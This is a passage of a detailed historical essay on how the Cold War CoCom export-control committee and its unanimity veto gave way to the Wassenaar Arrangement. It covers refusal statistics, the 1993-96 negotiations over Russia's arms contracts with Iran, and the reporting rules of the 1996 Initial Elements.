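# Origins of the Wassenaar Arrangement: from CoCom to the Initial Elements of 1996

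## CoCom and what its records show about the veto

The Wassenaar Arrangement is an agreement among governments to coordinate their controls on exports of conventional weapons and of civilian goods with military uses. Thirty-three states, including Russia, set it up in Vienna in July 1996. It replaced the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom), the Paris committee through which Western governments ran an embargo against communist countries from 1950 to 1994. CoCom had named targets, and any member could block another member's sale. Under Wassenaar, which names no target, each state decides alone what it will license. Some figures survive on how much the CoCom veto amounted to in practice, which helps explain why governments gave it up.

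An export control is a rule that certain goods or technologies may leave a country only with a government licence. The case for requiring a licence is obvious for missiles or warships, but less obvious for dual-use goods, which are civilian goods, software or technology that also have military uses, such as jet engines, air traffic control equipment and computers. The National Academies' *The U.S. and Multilateral Export Control Regimes* (1991) traces the Western interest in these goods to a military choice of the early 1950s. NATO could not match the Soviet bloc in troops and tanks, so it relied on better technology, and it had to keep that technology from the bloc even when ordinary firms were selling it.

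American officials recognised in 1948 that their export controls would not work if other countries sold the same goods. They began pressing the governments that received Marshall Plan aid, the American money for rebuilding Europe, to adopt parallel controls. In November 1949 the United States, Britain, France, Italy, the Netherlands, Belgium and Luxembourg agreed on a framework, and CoCom started work on 1 January 1950. Norway, Denmark, Canada and West Germany joined within months, Portugal in 1952, and Japan, Greece and Turkey in 1953. Spain and Australia followed in the 1980s. The seventeen members were then all of NATO except Iceland, plus Japan and Australia.

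CoCom controlled exports to the "proscribed destinations", which *For Whom the Bell Tolls* (Raanan, 1991) lists as the Soviet Union, China, Albania, Bulgaria, Czechoslovakia, Hungary, Poland, Romania, Mongolia, North Korea, Vietnam and Cambodia. The members kept three lists of controlled goods. The munitions list covered military items, and the atomic energy list covered fissionable materials, reactors and their parts. These two lists caused little argument. Most of the disputes were about the industrial list, which covered dual-use goods. The largest part of that list was an embargo on sales made without the committee's permission. Smaller parts allowed sales up to a set quantity, or allowed them freely as long as the seller's government monitored how the buyer used the goods and reported back.

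### An exception request, step by step

A firm that wanted to sell an embargoed item applied first to its own government, which could reject the application outright. For the less capable items on the list, the government could also approve the sale itself and notify the other member governments. *Export Controls* (1979), a report by the General Accounting Office (GAO), the audit agency of the US Congress, put these sales at about $100 million a year. More advanced items required an exception request, an application to CoCom to permit a single sale. These sales came to about $200 million a year.

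The other governments then reviewed the request, looking at the technical specifications, the buyer, the stated use, and whether the buyer could get the same thing from a country outside CoCom. In Washington, the State Department circulated the papers to Defense, Commerce, Energy and the Treasury, with the CIA advising, and could not send an answer to Paris until the departments agreed. One reluctant department could therefore stall the American answer, and with it a sale between, say, a French firm and a Polish factory.

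Delegates met weekly in Paris to review the requests. The rules called for a decision 18 days after submission. If a government had no answer by then, the case was extended automatically for two weeks, after which the requesting government could extend it a week at a time. Approval had to be unanimous, meaning that no member objected. The committee then advised the requesting government to approve the sale, approve part of it, or refuse it.

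The unanimity rule also governed changes to the lists, which the members reviewed every few years. An objection to a single sale always blocked it, because the embargo was the default, whereas an objection to a list change left the list as it was. One government could therefore block either the addition or the removal of an item. GAO stresses that unanimity guaranteed the United States a veto over any loosening. But the rule also constrained the United States, which never got Cuba added to the proscribed destinations, on which the members also had to agree. When it wanted to stop sales of large steel pipe for a Soviet oil pipeline in 1962, it took the matter to NATO because it knew that Britain would not agree in CoCom.

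A panel of the US National Academies later argued in *An Assessment of the Multilateral Export Control System* that adding items should require unanimity and removing them should require something less. It reasoned that a lone objector could keep a control in place but could not make the other governments believe in it, and they would then enforce it badly.

### What the figures show

The best counts of embargoed items come from *Multilateral Export Control Policy* (1979), by the US Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), a research office of Congress. CoCom did not publish its lists, so OTA relied on an estimate that the scholars Richard Cupitt and John McIntyre had assembled from published national lists and private interviews. They estimated that there were 86 embargoed items in November 1949 and 285 in January 1952, in the middle of the Korean War. The count fell to 170 by August 1954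 and 118 by July 1958, then rose slowly to 149 by 1976.

Unanimity plainly did not freeze the list. The United States, always the member with the longest list of its own, must have gone along with two very large cuts in the 1950s. (How large is hard to say, since an "item" can be one instrument or a whole class of machinery. GAO, writing in the same year as OTA, counted 105 categories once it had left out munitions and atomic energy.)

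For single sales OTA gives the outcome of every exception request from 1974 to 1977. The percentages below follow from its counts.

| Year | Requests | Refused | Refused, as share of all requests | Refused, as share of non-American requests | Withdrawn or still pending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 1,380 | 12 | 0.9% | 1.5% | 125 (9%) |
| 1975 | 1,798 | 22 | 1.2% | 2.2% | 130 (7%) |
| 1976 | 1,057 | 36 | 3.4% | 6.0% | 137 (13%) |
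| 1977 | 1,087 | 31 | 2.9% | 4.6% | 220 (20%) |

Over the four years the members refused 101 requests out of 5,322, or 1.9 per cent. On a quick reading, the veto hardly mattered.

In the mid-1970s, the export veto was mostly an American power over other countries' exports. The United States filed about 42 per cent of all requests, largely because it led the world in computers, yet none of the 101 refused requests was American, despite American firms' reputation as victims of strict controls. Excluding American requests therefore roughly doubles the refusal rate in some years. In 1977, the United States objected in 30 of the 31 refused cases, but OTA does not record how often another government also objected, so Washington may not have acted alone in all 30.

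The last column shows that by 1977 a fifth of the requests ended the year neither approved nor refused. The gap is larger by value. In 1976 the members approved sales worth $162 million and refused $24 million, while governments withdrew requests worth $187 million, almost none of it American. Some of these withdrawals were probably hidden vetoes, in which a government withdrew its request because it expected a refusal.

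Some withdrawals did not reflect opposition to the sale. Gong (2025), in *Computers for China*, a history based on archives in several countries, describes an IBM computer for a Chinese factory that the United States submitted to CoCom in 1978. Japan objected that it should be the one to apply, because IBM's Japanese subsidiary had assembled the machine. The United States withdrew its application, Japan submitted one, and the committee approved it. A table of outcomes would show one withdrawal and one approval, though no one had opposed the sale itself.

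A refusal rate also leaves out delay. In the first half of 1977 the United States decided only 41 of 202 requests by the first discussion date, and another 31 within the two-week extension. GAO also reviewed 76 requests that members had settled later that year. Excluding those that needed a separate American licence, GAO found that the United States had withheld its opinion for 36 days on average, compared with about one day for the slowest other member. For requests that were refused or withdrawn, together with a few old ones that were finally approved, the American average was 85 days. American officials had a partial defence, because in five of the longest cases the requesting government had sent too little information and took between 85 and 266 days to supply the rest.

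A French computer sale shows what could happen during such a wait. In 1974 the French subsidiary of the American firm Control Data and a French oil-survey company agreed to sell China a Cyber 172, a machine for processing seismic data, as part of a $6.7 million contract. According to Gong, the application reached Washington in May 1975. American officials worried that the Chinese military might use the computer and asked for safeguards, but Chinese officials disliked inspections. The company eventually offered to station a technician on site for eighteen months, and in October 1976 the American delegate in Paris withdrew the objection. The computer arrived in September 1979. The sale was formally approved, but the objection had changed its terms and delayed it by well over a year.

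The figure of 1.9 per cent leaves out sales that were never submitted to the committee in Paris. The veto was stronger than the figure suggests if firms dropped deals because they expected an American objection, and weaker if governments let goods go without asking. People at the time believed that both happened. OTA reports that governments kept awkward cases out of the committee far more often than they openly defied it, either by deciding that no request was necessary or by settling the matter between capitals, as Britain did when it first proposed selling Harrier jets to China. Nobody has a count of the deals that firms dropped or the sales that governments did not submit. A later GAO report found that the US government still did not publish the exceptions that CoCom granted, mainly for confidentiality.

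### A veto with no law behind it

A government could ignore a CoCom refusal, though it would annoy its allies. CoCom had no treaty or charter, and OTA doubted that its founders had ever written their understanding down. People usually called it a gentlemen's agreement. The CIA's *COCOM Book Cable*, a short briefing from the early 1980s, states that the unanimity rule gave every country a veto but that no decision was binding under international law. A State Department official told Congress in 1976 that the committee's actions were in effect recommendations. They gained force only when each government wrote them into its own licensing rules. Firms that broke those rules could be prosecuted at home.

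A member could override a veto by declaring a "national interest exception" and going ahead with the sale. A State Department official whom OTA considered well informed thought that members had done this about 12 times in 30 years. This is one person's estimate, but if it is roughly right, members rarely used the exception.

Raanan argues that pressure among the members, above all from the United States, had turned CoCom's gentlemen's agreement into a binding treaty in all but name. He adds that a member that abandoned it might even lose a legal argument, because the others had relied on its word. The point about pressure is convincing, but the legal conclusion goes further than the evidence, since governments keep to arrangements for many reasons without thinking themselves bound.

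In CoCom's early years, one such reason was the risk of losing American aid. Under the Battle Act of 1951, Washington threatened to end aid to any country that shipped embargoed goods to the communist bloc. It never did so, and by the mid-1950s Western Europe's trade with the East was worth more than the aid. American control of re-exports was a more lasting source of pressure. A European firm that built American parts into a product needed Washington's permission to re-export it, and more than a quarter of the requests that other members submitted in 1977 involved American parts or technology. American law required this permission whatever the committee decided. It is therefore hard to say how much of the allies' restraint came from CoCom's unanimity rule and how much from their dependence on American components.

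The dispute over China gives clearer evidence of what happened when a large member strongly opposed a control. During the Korean War, the members set up a separate China Committee and applied a longer embargo list to China than to the Soviet Union, a gap known as the China differential. According to the State Department, the China list covered most major industrial categories, while the Soviet list included only a few selected items from each. From 1954 on, according to a CIA account, Britain, Japan, France and West Germany pushed to close the gap.

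They began by using the exceptions procedure. Kalijarvi, in *Memorandum From the Deputy Assistant Secretary of State for Economic Affairs*, put the exceptions presented for China at $3 million in 1954, $10 million in 1955 and more than $79 million in 1956. Selwyn Lloyd, the British foreign secretary, told Parliament in January 1957 that any relaxation had to come in consultation with allies, but that the procedure "gives us some latitude" (Hansard, 1957). Four months later, after three weeks of talks in the China Committee, Lloyd announced that Britain would apply the same lists to China and the Soviet bloc (Hansard, 1957). Britain had not waited for unanimity. According to GAO, the other members followed because they believed they had no alternative, even though the United States was still paying out significant aid.

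So the veto worked for hundreds of small decisions but failed on a big one. Blocking the sale of a single computer had few consequences for the objecting government and gave the other side little reason for a public fight. But CoCom had no way to force Britain to follow a whole policy that its government had rejected.

### From Afghanistan to 1990

The refusal rates of the 1970s come from a period of easier relations with Moscow and should not be treated as typical of CoCom's whole history. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979, the United States stopped requesting exceptions for the Soviet Union and persuaded the other members to do the same. OTA's 1983 follow-up study, *Technology and East-West Trade*, describes the American version of this "no exceptions" policy, which still allowed medical and safety goods and a few sales that served Western security. The Carter administration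 did not extend the policy to Eastern Europe. Where it applied, a low number of refusals would mean little, because governments had agreed in advance not to request exceptions.

In January 1982 ministers attended a CoCom meeting for the first time in 25 years. In the list review that followed, members added machine tools, robotics, software and equipment for making semiconductors. They also dropped lower-level computers as part of a compromise that ended ten years of argument. The National Academies panel judged the system "reasonably effective, albeit imperfect".

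CoCom's famous lapse involved firms breaking export rules and had nothing to do with the veto. Between 1980 and 1984 Toshiba Machine of Japan sold the Soviet Union advanced milling machines for ship propellers, and the Norwegian firm Kongsberg Vaapenfabrik supplied the computer equipment to run them. The sales broke Japanese and Norwegian export rules, which followed CoCom's guidelines. Members of the US Congress believed that the machines had improved the propellers of Soviet submarines, and in 1988 Congress passed retroactive sanctions to punish the sale. Japan and Norway tightened their laws. In January 1988 CoCom's members set up a working party on common standards of licensing and enforcement. This was a sensible focus, because unanimity among governments does not stop a firm from breaking its own country's rules.

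China had moved from the strictest treatment to the mildest. At the end of the 1960s, the members introduced a second, narrower China differential covering 42 items, and by March 1975 only computers remained on it. In 1985, on an American proposal, they changed the rules in China's favor, letting governments approve more advanced goods for China than for other proscribed destinations without a full review in Paris. Officials called the new threshold the China Green Line. The United States, which had filed most of its exception requests for the Soviet Union, now filed them mainly for China. In June 1990, as they began cutting the industrial list, the members also agreed to special treatment in limited areas for Poland, Hungary and Czechoslovakia.

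## The end of CoCom and the negotiations of 1993 to 1996

The list cuts that began in June 1990 continued into 1992. In 1991 the members replaced the old industrial list with a shorter "core list". They also began to work with the countries their controls had targeted, through a new body called the CoCom Cooperation Forum. Lipson (1999), in *The Reincarnation of CoCom*, sees the Forum as a forerunner of the Partnership for Peace, NATO's programme of cooperation with former Warsaw Pact states. The members were also shifting their attention from the old Soviet bloc to proliferation, the spread of dangerous weapons to any country that might misuse them.

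American licensing figures give a rough idea of how much the United States had already relaxed its controls. Lynn Davis, the under secretary of state who coordinated the American side of the talks on a successor to CoCom, presented them to the Senate in *Export Controls and Non-proliferation Regimes in the Post-Cold War World* (Davis, 1994). Officials had reviewed about 120,000 licences a year for dual-use goods in the mid-1980s and 27,000 in 1993, and she expected about 16,000 for 1994. These figures cover all American dual-use controls, including those unrelated to CoCom. Even so, almost nine-tenths of the fall had happened by the end of 1993, while CoCom was still operating.

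### Who ended CoCom?

Accounts differ on who started the closure of CoCom. The American delegation to the Wassenaar Arrangement later traced it to the summit between Bill Clinton and Boris Yeltsin in Vancouver in April 1993. A declassified record of one of their sessions, the White House's *Meeting with Russian President Boris Yeltsin on Security Issues* (1993), supports this only in part. Yeltsin handed over five pages on CoCom and other American restrictions. He complained that CoCom was blocking the Ilyushin-96, an aircraft that nineteen American firms were working on, and that a firm in British Columbia could not buy Russian helicopters. The second complaint is odd, since CoCom restricted sales to Russia, not purchases from it. Clinton promised to review the restrictions left over from the Cold War to see which ones Washington could repeal or modify, but he did not promise in that session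 to close CoCom.

The journalist Michael Lelyveld wrote in 1998 that Germany had demanded an end to CoCom after the Soviet Union broke up. Lipson quotes this claim, but none of his other sources on the closure single out Germany. The 1994 yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, which he also cites, found that the main push for closure had come from the United States.

American officials' accounts of CoCom's end changed over time. In February 1994 Davis said that Washington and its allies had together concluded that CoCom had outlived its purpose and nobody could sustain it. John Holum, a senior State Department adviser, later told a Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs hearing, published as *The Wassenaar Arrangement and the Future of Multilateral Export Controls* (2000), that the allies had reached this view first. He said the United States joined them only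 after it became clear that they would no longer follow CoCom's procedures. The committee's chairman, Fred Thompson, was puzzled because he had always read that the United States took the lead. Holum conceded that he had been running a different agency in 1993 and had not been at the centre of events.

Davis was asking the Senate to pass a bill that would streamline export licensing, so it suited her to present the end of CoCom as sensible modernisation. Six years later, Holum was facing a chairman who thought the administration had loosened controls too far, so it suited him to say that the allies had left it no choice.

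Lipson reports that, in most accounts, CoCom closed despite American attempts to save it with further concessions, such as a unilateral cut in controls on information technology in September 1993. But the United States had already proposed a replacement to its allies by then, so the cut can hardly have been an attempt to save CoCom. Eric Noehrenberg's 1995 study, which Lipson summarises, fits the dates better. It argues that quarrels among the members and pressure from Yeltsin and the Georgian leader Eduard Shevardnadze persuaded American officials that CoCom could not last, and that they then chose to pursue a looser arrangement. On this reading, the United States made the first formal move because it expected to lose the old system anyway. It is much less certain how firmly the allies had refused to continue with CoCom by mid-1993, because the testimony on that point comes from American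 officials.

Stephen Bryen, a former Pentagon official, contradicted other accounts by claiming that the Clinton administration had set out to eliminate CoCom and that the Russians had saved export controls. Lipson found no other report that agreed with him.

### The American proposal and the gap after CoCom

Davis told the Senate that the mid-1993 proposal had four aims. The United States wanted to deal firmly with "dangerous states", meaning Iraq, Iran, North Korea and Libya. It wanted Russia and the other former Soviet republics to build proper export controls. It also wanted governments to coordinate their controls on conventional arms and sensitive dual-use goods, for the first time outside the East-West embargo. Finally, it wanted to address the disadvantage American exporters faced when Washington barred a sale to a country such as Iran and other governments did not.

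After the Gulf War of 1991, governments learned how far Iraq's weapons programmes had come. According to Lipson, the shock convinced them that they still needed some form of joint control after the Soviet threat had gone.

Experts from the member governments discussed the proposal over several meetings. On 16 November 1993, in The Hague, the seventeen members agreed to end CoCom and set up a new arrangement, provisionally called the New Forum. They meant to do both by 31 March 1994 but met that date only for the closure, which they confirmed at a meeting on 29 and 30 March in Wassenaar, a Dutch town near The Hague. By CoCom's last day, nobody had told its staff of about twenty what role, if any, they would have in the new arrangement.

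The members agreed to keep using CoCom's lists, with each government applying them through its own licensing. Some people called this interim period "NoCom". Governments had no export veto for more than two years before they settled the rules of CoCom's replacement.

The talks now included six countries that had cooperated with CoCom without joining it: Austria, Finland, Ireland, New Zealand, Sweden and Switzerland. The Wassenaar Arrangement's own chronology describes three working groups. One drafted the goals, rules and procedures, another drew up the lists of controlled goods, and a third handled administration. Frans Engering, a Dutch official who had chaired CoCom when it ended, presided over the negotiations. In late October 1994 he still expected to have the New Forum in place by the end of the year.

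### Russia's arms contracts with Iran

Russia's arms sales to Iran were the obstacle. Russia wanted to be a founding member, but the United States wanted it to stop arming Iran first. At Vancouver, Yeltsin had told Clinton that he would either forbid arms sales to Iran or limit them to small arms. Nine months later, in Moscow, Davis told Yeltsin that Russia had become Iran's main supplier, with $600 million of deliveries in a year, including advanced fighter aircraft and tanks. Clinton argued that membership would be worth far more to Russia than the profits from these sales. According to the White House's *Second Expanded Bilateral Session with President Boris Yeltsin of Russia* (1994), Yeltsin replied that cancelling the contract would cost $4.3 billion in penalties.

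By September Yeltsin was citing a smaller figure, $500 million, according to the White House's *Meeting with President Boris Yeltsin* (1994), a record of talks in Washington. Neither record explains the difference. The larger sum may have covered the whole contract and the smaller one only what Russia had yet to deliver, or both may have been figures chosen for bargaining. Yeltsin now offered to make no new deals, to honour the old ones, and to tell the Americans what those contained. Clinton said they could go forward on those terms. Yeltsin also wanted Russia to help write the rules of the new arrangement as an equal, rather than join one that others had already designed.

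The next day Yeltsin made the pledge in public. The Los Angeles Times' *Yeltsin Pledges to End Arms Sales to Iran* (1994) quotes his promise to fulfil a 1988 contract and sign no new ones, and reports that American officials immediately warned of loopholes. In The Moscow Times' *Iran Contests Promise*, an unnamed senior Iranian official said that the 1988 contract was effectively open-ended, so the promise changed nothing. The pledge's effect depended on what the old contracts covered, and if the official was right, Russia could keep its word and still supply Iran for years.

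Delegates met in Wassenaar on 21 and 22 December 1994 but could not agree on Russia's admission because of its existing contracts to supply Iran with Kilo-class submarines, T-72 tanks and fighter aircraft. The United States reportedly pressed the others to start without Russia. Most European governments refused because they thought an arrangement without Russia would be neither effective nor legitimate. They and Japan were ready to admit Russia first and settle the Iranian sales later. Pyotr Litavrin, a Russian official whom Lipson cites, wrote that the United States and Canada, with some sympathy from Britain, had held up Russia's entry partly because they also wanted Russia to improve its export controls.

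In March 1995 the foreign ministers of the European Union suggested inviting Russia to join the discussions. The American position shifted over the next three months. At a summit in Moscow on 10 May, Russia agreed not to sign new contracts for arms or associated items with Iran, and the United States restated its support for Russia as a founding member. Vice President Al Gore and the Russian prime minister, Viktor Chernomyrdin, recorded the details on 30 June in an aide-memoire, a diplomatic note of the two governments' understanding. The United States treated it as a political promise that did not bind either side under international law.

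The agreement allowed Russia to complete its existing contracts with Iran but required it to end all arms transfers there by 31 December 1999. Russia listed the pending deliveries in an annex so that it could not add weapons later and claim they were covered by those contracts. The list reportedly included tanks, armoured vehicles, a Kilo-class submarine, torpedoes and aerial bombs, according to the Arms Control Association's *Congress Levies Accusations on Gore-Chernomyrdin Deal*. In return, the United States would take "appropriate steps" to spare Russia any penalties under American law for the listed deliveries.

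The outline of this bargain was public in 1995, but the text did not come out until October 2000, when The New York Times quoted from it while Gore was running for president. A few days before the election, the Republican congressman Weldon (2000) put two paragraphs of the text into the Congressional Record in a speech, *Transfer of Russian Technology to Israel's Enemies*. Republicans accused Gore of secretly agreeing to ignore a 1992 law he had co-sponsored as a senator, which called for sanctions on countries that supplied Iran or Iraq with destabilising advanced weapons.

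Their best evidence was a letter of January 2000 from the secretary of state, Madeleine Albright, to her Russian counterpart. She wrote that without the aide-memoire Russia's sales "would have been subject to sanctions". John Barker, a State Department official, answered the charge in testimony printed in the Washington File's *State Nonproliferation Official on Russian Arms Talks* (2000). He said that lawyers, intelligence analysts and senior officers had reviewed the list before Gore signed and had found nothing on it that required sanctions. He said Albright had stressed the worst possible consequences to get information from Moscow. That explanation fits poorly with her unqualified statement about the law. Still, the Arms Control Association also concluded that the older deals did not appear to be sanctionable, and the 1992 act let the president decide what counted as destabilising. Most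 of the Clinton Library's records on the matter remain closed.

Russia did not fully keep the understanding. *Russia to Bow Out of 1995 Deal Banning Arms Trade With Iran* (Boese, 2000) cites a congressional estimate that Russia sold Iran about $200 million of weapons between 1996 and 1999. Russia also missed the deadline for the old deliveries, and in November 2000 it gave notice that it would withdraw. Foreign Minister Igor Ivanov blamed the publicity, but an American official called this a pretext.

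In 1995, though, the understanding removed the obstacle to Russia's entry, largely on the terms that most Europeans had favoured in December. Russia joined with its Iranian contracts still running and more than four years left to complete them. The United States got a final date and a written list, which the Europeans had been willing to leave for later. Barker admitted that Washington had little direct leverage. It was asking Russia to give up billions of dollars in sales in return for membership of a group that would restrict its sales further.

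### The Hague declaration and the breakdown in Vienna

Russia joined the talks at a meeting on 11 and 12 September 1995, together with the Czech Republic, Hungary, Poland and Slovakia. It then had about three months to influence an agreement that others had been drafting since early 1994. But it also met informally with the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Italy in a smaller group on conventional arms. According to Lipson's sources, the French and Russian delegations resisted American conditions there, while Japan, the Netherlands and Norway, which were outside the group, pressed it to reach a result.

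On 19 December 1995 the twenty-eight governments agreed in Wassenaar to establish the arrangement, which they named after the town, and announced it with a declaration at the Peace Palace in The Hague. They chose Vienna for its secretariat and set up a committee to prepare the first plenary, the meeting of all participating states. They had not yet settled some of the basic rules, and the plenary, which opened in Vienna on 2 April 1996, broke down over one of them.

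The rule concerned undercuts, in which one state approves essentially the same sale that another has refused. The other delegations wanted a state to report an undercut when it issued the licence, but Russia wanted to report only after the sale was complete. Only early notice would give the government that had refused the sale a chance to dissuade the other before the goods left. The United States would not go ahead with the secretariat until Russia agreed to early notice, and one Western delegate told The New York Times that "we were not able to accept a sham of an organization".

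Each side suspected the other's motives. Lelyveld later reported that Moscow had wanted to use other countries' refusals as leads for its own sales. Many Russians believed that the United States was using export controls to capture Russian arms markets. Both fears were reasonable, because competitors can learn from a denial notification that a buyer is looking.

Another obstacle, besides Russia, was French and German resistance to American efforts to name Iran and Iraq as targets. An American official complained of "some weird dynamic" between Washington and Bonn over the management of Atlantic relations. The arrangement's chronology records only that the delegates could not reach consensus on all issues and suspended the meeting.

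The delegates reconvened on 11 July, many fearing that another failure would end the project. Engering had stepped aside in frustration, and Staffan Sohlman of the Swedish foreign ministry took his place. This time the Russians accepted the text they had rejected in April, and on 12 July the delegates adopted the Initial Elements, the founding document. Lipson describes an atmosphere of crisis in which almost every open question was resolved. That may explain why the delegates settled, but not why Russia was the one to give way. By the end of the year they still had not agreed on who should run the secretariat, since neither the American nor the German candidate had enough support.

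By then the membership had almost doubled from CoCom's seventeen.

| Date | States added | Total |
|---|---|---|
| November 1993 | The CoCom members | 17 |
| March 1994 | Austria, Finland, Ireland, New Zealand, Sweden, Switzerland | 23 |
| September 1995 | Russia, Czech Republic, Hungary, Poland, Slovakia | 28 |
| April 1996 | Argentina, South Korea, Romania | 31 |
| July 1996 | Bulgaria, Ukraine | 33 |

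The table follows the arrangement's chronology. Lipson lists Ukraine instead of Romania as joining in April, which gives the same totals. The chronology is probably more reliable here because it lists each new member by name and date.

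## What the Initial Elements of July 1996 say

The Initial Elements, which the delegates adopted on 12 July 1996, are a short document with nine sections and five appendices, the last of which contains the control lists. The document is not a treaty. Baroness Chalker told the House of Lords on 23 July that the arrangement rested on "political, not legal commitment" (Hansard, 1996). CoCom had no force in international law either, but its unanimity rule covered individual sales as well as the lists. The Initial Elements keep unanimity, now called consensus, only for decisions of the arrangement itself. A participating state can therefore block a change to the lists or the admission of a new member, but not another state's export.

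### The purposes

The first paragraph of Section I of the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Initial Elements* says that states are to promote transparency and "greater responsibility" in transfers of arms and dual-use goods, and so prevent "destabilising accumulations". The document does not define that term. Governments took up the question in December 1998, when they approved a non-binding list of things to ask about a buyer, such as its motives and military doctrine.

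Under the second paragraph, states are to complement the existing groups that control nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and missiles, without duplicating their work. The third covers cooperation to keep arms and sensitive dual-use goods from military users if the situation in a region, or the behaviour of a state, becomes "a cause for serious concern". The fourth breaks with CoCom by providing that the arrangement "will not be directed against any state or group of states". It also provides that the arrangement will not impede genuine civilian trade or interfere with states' right to acquire the means of self-defence under Article 51 of the UN Charter.

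The third and fourth paragraphs are in tension, since concern about a state's behaviour must eventually be concern about a particular state. One way to reconcile them is that a country could fall under suspicion for what it did and get out again by behaving differently, whereas CoCom had embargoed a fixed group of communist countries. But the document contains no procedure for deciding whose behaviour is bad enough and attaches no automatic consequence to such behaviour. American officials spoke of an understanding about Iran, Iraq, Libya and North Korea that does not appear in the text.

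### Licences and lists

Clause II.3 makes the decision to allow or refuse any transfer "the sole responsibility of each participating state", with no exception for the most dangerous goods. States also carry out everything else in the arrangement at their own discretion, under their own laws and policies.

Section III sets out what the states did agree to do in common. They "will control all items" on two lists, one of munitions and one of dual-use goods. In practice this means requiring a licence, which the government may grant. Chalker told the Lords that the new lists were shorter than the earlier ones, to the benefit of British industry, and that the target date for applying them was 1 November 1996.

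The dual-use list has two tiers. Tier 1 is the whole list, and tier 2 is an annex of sensitive items. A small subset of tier 2 covers very sensitive items, such as materials for stealth aircraft and equipment for detecting submarines. States promise "extreme vigilance" for this subset, but each is to exercise it by applying its own national conditions and criteria. They are to compare their practices "at a later stage".

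A footnote weakens the promise to control everything listed, which is the firmest common obligation in the document. It records that France and Russia, two of the largest arms exporters, view the list as a "reference list" drawn up to help in selecting dual-use goods that could contribute to a country's own arms production. On that view, the list is closer to a guide than to a set of items that a government must license. The practical effect of this reservation is hard to judge, since a government that required licences for every item could still approve every sale.

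Ukraine probably joined France and Russia in the footnote in July 1996. The copy of the text that names only France and Russia is undated, and may be a draft from before Ukraine's arrival at the July meeting. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Basic Documents* (2006), compiled by its secretariat, lists all three countries in the footnote. The 2015 edition of *Basic Documents* includes the secretariat's record of every amendment since July 1996. That record shows that France was removed from the footnote in 2009, at its own request, but it has no amendment adding Ukraine.

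### What governments tell one another

Because member states do not jointly review sales, the arrangement depends on them sharing information. Clause II.2 describes the general exchange of information as voluntary. Sections V and VI are more definite about particular reports, all of which concern buyers outside the arrangement.

| Goods | Refused licences | Approved sales |
|---|---|---|
| Dual-use goods in tier 1 only | Totals, twice a year | No report |
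| Sensitive dual-use goods (tier 2), including the very sensitive ones | Each refusal, preferably within 30 days and at most within 60 | Totals, twice a year |
| Arms in seven categories | No report | Deliveries, every six months |

A state has to notify the other participants that it refused a sale only if its reasons for refusing are relevant to the arrangement's purposes. The Initial Elements do not say who judges relevance, so presumably the refusing government decides.

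The arms categories come from the UN Register of Conventional Arms, through which governments report their weapons imports and exports to the United Nations. They are battle tanks, armoured combat vehicles, large-calibre artillery, combat aircraft, attack helicopters, warships, and missiles or missile systems. Appendix 3 sets thresholds for most of them. A tank counts if it weighs at least 16.5 tonnes and has a main gun of at least 75 mm. Artillery counts from 100 mm, and a warship counts from 750 tonnes, or below that if it can launch missiles or torpedoes with a range of at least 25 km. The categories do not include rifles or other small arms, and the missile category expressly excludes ground-to-air missiles. Reports give the quantity, the receiving country and, except for missiles, the model. They cover only deliveries, so other governments learn of a sale after the arms have arrived.

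Clause II.4 contains the rule on undercuts, over which the April meeting had broken down. A refusal by one state does not oblige the others to refuse similar sales. But if a state approves "an essentially identical transaction" within three years of another's refusal, it must notify all the other participating states, preferably within 30 days and no later than 60. The document does not define "essentially identical", so a government could argue that a slightly different model, or a different firm in the buyer's country, made the transaction a new one.

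Read alone, the notice rule in clause II.4 covers everything on the lists, and the undated early copy sets no limit on it. However, the government news service that distributed Holum's Senate testimony, *Wassenaar Arrangement and the Future of Multilateral Export Controls* (2000), said in its summary that members disclosed undercuts only for the most sensitive items. Holum himself did not describe the scope of the existing rule. He asked for "some form of a no-undercut provision for dual use denials", which would be stronger than a notice requirement.

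The July 1996 text most likely limited the undercut notice to sensitive and very sensitive items. Both of the secretariat's later editions have a footnote setting this limit, and the record of amendments does not list that footnote as an addition. The record does include France's exit from the other footnote, so the secretariat would probably have recorded the addition of this one too.

The reporting forms support the same conclusion. For a refusal in tier 1, a state reports the destination, the item, the number of licences and the reason, but not the buyer, so another government could hardly know whether it was about to approve the same sale. For tier 2, the notice includes the names and addresses of the buyer and any middlemen, and the stated use. Arms fall outside the rule because states do not have to report refused arms sales.

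### The same sale in 1978 and 1997

A hypothetical case under CoCom shows how much had changed. Suppose that on 2 May 1978 Italy asks the committee for permission to sell an embargoed machine tool to a factory in Leningrad. The committee should decide by 20 May. The United States has not answered by then, so the deadline is automatically extended by two weeks, to 3 June, after which Italy can extend it a week at a time. The United States eventually objects. Every other member accepts the sale, but approval must be unanimous, so the committee advises Italy to refuse it. Italy can then allow the export only by defying its allies and declaring a national interest exception.

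Suppose that on 3 February 1997 the United States refuses to license a tier 2 machine tool for a factory in India, which was not then a participating state. The United States should notify the other participating states by 5 March and must do so by 4 April. Italy, as a participating state, would then know the buyer, the item and the American reasons for the refusal.

Eighteen months after the refusal, on 3 August 1998, Italy approves an essentially identical sale to the same factory. The Initial Elements do not require Italy to consult the United States first, although Holum testified that governments encouraged consultation in such cases. Because the approval falls within three years of the American refusal, Italy should notify the others by 2 September and must do so by 2 October. The United States can complain and try to talk Italy out of the sale, but it cannot stop it, and the document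 provides no penalty or appeal.

Italy also does not have to hold the machine until the others have received its notice. If the machine is already in stock, it can ship on the day of the approval, up to 60 days before the United States receives the notice. If it takes six months to build, the others have more time to persuade Italy not to ship it. The early notice that the Western delegations won in July therefore helps only when delivery is slow.

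If Italy approved the sale after 3 February 2000, it would not have to give an undercut notice. The licence would appear only in Italy's twice-yearly totals for sensitive goods, which give the item, quantity and destination but not the buyer's name.

If the buyer is the factory from 1978, in what is now St Petersburg, the notification rules do not apply, because they cover only sales to non-participating states and Russia is a participating state. The United States would not have to report its refusal, nor Italy its approval, and Italy might never learn of the refusal. Both governments would still require a licence, since the promise to control listed goods has no exemption for fellow members, and either could ask the other about the sale through diplomatic channels. But a sale that CoCom would have examined in Paris for weeks could now go through without any report to the other members.

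### What one state can block

Clause VII.5 requires consensus for "all decisions in the framework of this arrangement". That includes decisions on the budget, the reporting rules and changes to the lists, which states are to review regularly. As in CoCom, a single objection can stop an item from being added or removed. A government that fails to get an item added can still control it under its own law, but without an agreement that the others will do the same.

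Admission also needs consensus. Section VIII opens the arrangement to states anywhere that meet the criteria in Appendix 4, which is phrased as a list of factors to consider:

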